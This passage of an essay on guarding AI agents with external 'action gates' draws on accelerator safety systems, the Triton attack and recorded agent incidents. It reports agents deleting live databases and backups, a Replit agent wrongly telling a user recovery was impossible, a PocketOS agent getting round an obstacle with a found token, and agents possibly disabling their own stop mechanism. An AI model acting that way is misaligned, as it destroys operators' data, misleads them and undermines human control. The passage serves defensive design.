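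These figures measure how often models followed planted instructions, not how often a gate then allowed the resulting action. A gate with fixed rules doesn't interpret the email, so instructions in the email can't directly affect the gate. A gate that uses a language model loses this advantage if it reads the same text as the agent.

### Most known accidents look like mistakes

One could reasonably object that companies should worry less about opponents, because the recorded accidents with agents mostly involve error. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) describes three deletions of live databases, none of which involved an attacker. One was the PocketOS accident. In July 2025, an agent on the coding platform Replit reportedly deleted a database during a freeze on changes. It told the user that recovery was impossible, but the platform's rollback restored the data. In February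 2026, an agent at DataTalks.Club used an outdated record of the company's cloud systems and deleted a live database along with its automatic backups. Amazon's support staff restored the database a day later from an internal copy.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) separates harm that has happened from harm that researchers have shown to be possible. It puts the Replit deletion in the first group. A June 2025 demonstration that a planted email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak data is in the second group because nobody had documented harm to a customer.

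These examples fit the objection but don't establish what share of accidents involves error. The record may also be biased, since a company soon notices that a database is missing but may never learn that someone has copied one.

The objection is right about what to build first. A rule that no agent may delete a live database applies equally to a confused agent and a hijacked one. In all three deletions, instructions failed to stop the agent, and a layer it could not reach saved the data. A company can add such a layer without deciding which threat is more likely.

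If the gate's rules omit an obscure command, an agent that makes occasional mistakes may never use that command, but an opponent has a reason to look for it. Similarly, the agent at DataTalks.Club deleted the automatic backups as part of the same operation, whereas someone who wanted a ransom would try to destroy every copy.

Asking whether an agent will keep trying after being blocked is more useful than asking whether it is hostile. PocketOS had no attacker, but its agent met an obstacle and found a way around it. A plan that covered only isolated mistakes would not have accounted for this behavior.

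### An attack on a plant's safety controllers

In 2017, attackers targeted the safety system at a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. Its controllers, much like SLAC's, were there to shut down the process when conditions became dangerous.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* (2022) summarises an indictment of a programmer at a Russian defence research institute. Prosecutors allege that the programmer and others installed malicious software called Triton on a plant's safety system. They allege that Triton was meant to disable the safety system while the plant appeared to run normally, but that it instead caused a fault, and the safety system shut down the plant twice.

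The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) explains that the attackers reached the safety system through the plant's other networks. Several controllers detected an anomaly caused by bugs in the malware and put the plant in a safe state. Investigators found the malware while looking into the shutdown. The FBI calls the attack the first designed to allow physical damage and loss of life at a plant running in an unsafe condition, and expects attackers to keep targeting safety systems.

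The fail-safe design helped only because the attackers' malware had a bug, which triggered a shutdown as a broken wire would have. Working malware might not have caused a trip. An unexplained trip can therefore be a sign of tampering, which is another reason to find its cause before resetting.

Accelerator engineers would recognize the FBI's advice, which includes isolated networks, locked cabinets, one-way links for status data and regular checks on the physical keys that allow reprogramming. Tao notes that SLAC keeps its safety controllers off the general control network partly to prevent cyber-attacks. In Carrone's comparison of protection systems, staff can load new personnel-protection programs only through a local connection, which guards against both accidents and sabotage. But someone on the control network could still alter the operators' display, so a normal display doesn't prove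 that the system is working.

An action gate is an attractive target for the same reason a safety controller is. If it holds the credentials for a company's payments, databases and machinery, anyone who takes it over gets all of them. A separate gate for each would limit the loss. The FBI also recommends an alarm whenever a safety controller is in programming mode. A company could similarly alert two people whenever someone opens the gate's rules for editing.

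### When safety and security conflict

A locked door keeps intruders out but may trap people in a fire. *Model-Based Safety and Security Engineering* (2018) illustrates this conflict between safety and security with emergency doors, which let people escape but may also let unauthorised people in. *Addressing Security and Privacy Challenges in Internet of Things* (2018) gives the example of cars that unlock their doors after a collision. A thief who can make the car register a collision that hasn't happened can unlock it.

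SLAC's emergency entrance is a good compromise because anyone can use it, but using it shuts off the beam. A company can copy this for the emergency account that lets staff repair a database when the gate has failed. Staff should keep the account's credential where no agent can reach it. Using the account should immediately suspend the agents' access and alert someone on duty, unlike the forced-door alarm in SLAC's empty control room.

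Emergency stops have a similar problem. Anyone near a machine should be able to stop it without a password, but this also lets a malicious person interrupt the work. A gate that refuses every call when it fails has the same weakness, because anyone who can crash it can stop all the agents behind it. This risk is usually acceptable if stopping is safe. Restarting should be much harder than stopping, as it is at SLAC.

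Safety and security requirements can also conflict over updates, because a security flaw needs a quick repair but configuration control requires review and a full test. The manufacturer of the controllers in the Triton attack released a corrected version in June 2018, but the FBI reported in March 2022 that plants were still using older versions, possibly in part because of the effort of retesting. A company can reduce the delay by preparing and automating the gate's tests in advance, so that an urgent repair takes hours instead of months.

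### What security engineering adds

Protection against an opponent needs several additions to the accelerator pattern.

| Addition | What helps at an accelerator | What an agent's gate needs |
|---|---|---|
| No unguarded path to the effect | Thick walls and a known number of doors | A service that accepts dangerous calls only from the gate |
| Narrow credentials | Keys that stay in a rack until an operator releases them | A credential for one operation on one target, which expires when the job ends |
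| Authenticated approvals | An operator in a staffed control room | Proof of who approved the exact action |
| Signed rules | Locked racks and controlled drawings | Rules that the gate loads only with a valid signature |
| Logs the agent can't alter | Latches and a control-room logbook | Records under an account to which the agent can't write |

The first addition matters most because the other four do little if the agent can reach the service directly. Khan's gate, for example, depended on the operating system to block other network routes.

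The Australian Signals Directorate recommends most of the others. It also advises checking permission at every request, since a decision made when the agent started may be out of date. For high-impact actions, it recommends credentials issued only when an agent needs them. At PocketOS, the agent could not have used the token it found if the token had expired when the work on web domains was finished.

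A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. Unlike the fingerprint described earlier, it also shows that somebody with the secret key approved the rules, though not that the rules are sensible. The secret key has to stay out of the agent's reach.

Logs need to contain more than the agent's name and the action. In the purchasing scenario, every entry would correctly name the purchasing agent, but an investigator would also need to know which tool or document the agent had used just before it changed the contract. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends recording this information.

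### A stop that the agent can't tamper with

A particle beam can't interfere with the emergency button, but an AI agent with access to its own stop mechanism might disable it by mistake or because stopping would prevent it from finishing a task. An international consensus on AI safety research, which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries and followed a meeting in Singapore in May 2026, addressed this problem. Its companion report on agents defines interruptibility as people's ability to safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, through means the agent can't tamper with.

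The report recommends placing the shutdown mechanism outside the agent's reasoning process, under the control of the surrounding system. It makes whoever controls that system responsible for halting the agent and, when necessary, reversing its effects. This is a demanding standard because nobody can reverse every payment or injury.

### A forged invoice

Even a gate with all these protections can let through a harmful request if its rules allow it. Suppose an outsider emails a forged invoice for $900 and the agent asks to pay it. The payment is below the limit, the credential is valid, the log is accurate, and nobody has bypassed the gate.

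A fixed rule can still help if it covers the recipient as well as the amount. The gate could allow payments only to accounts on an approved list that the agent can't edit. Before adding an account, an employee would call the supplier on a number the company already had, not the one on the invoice.
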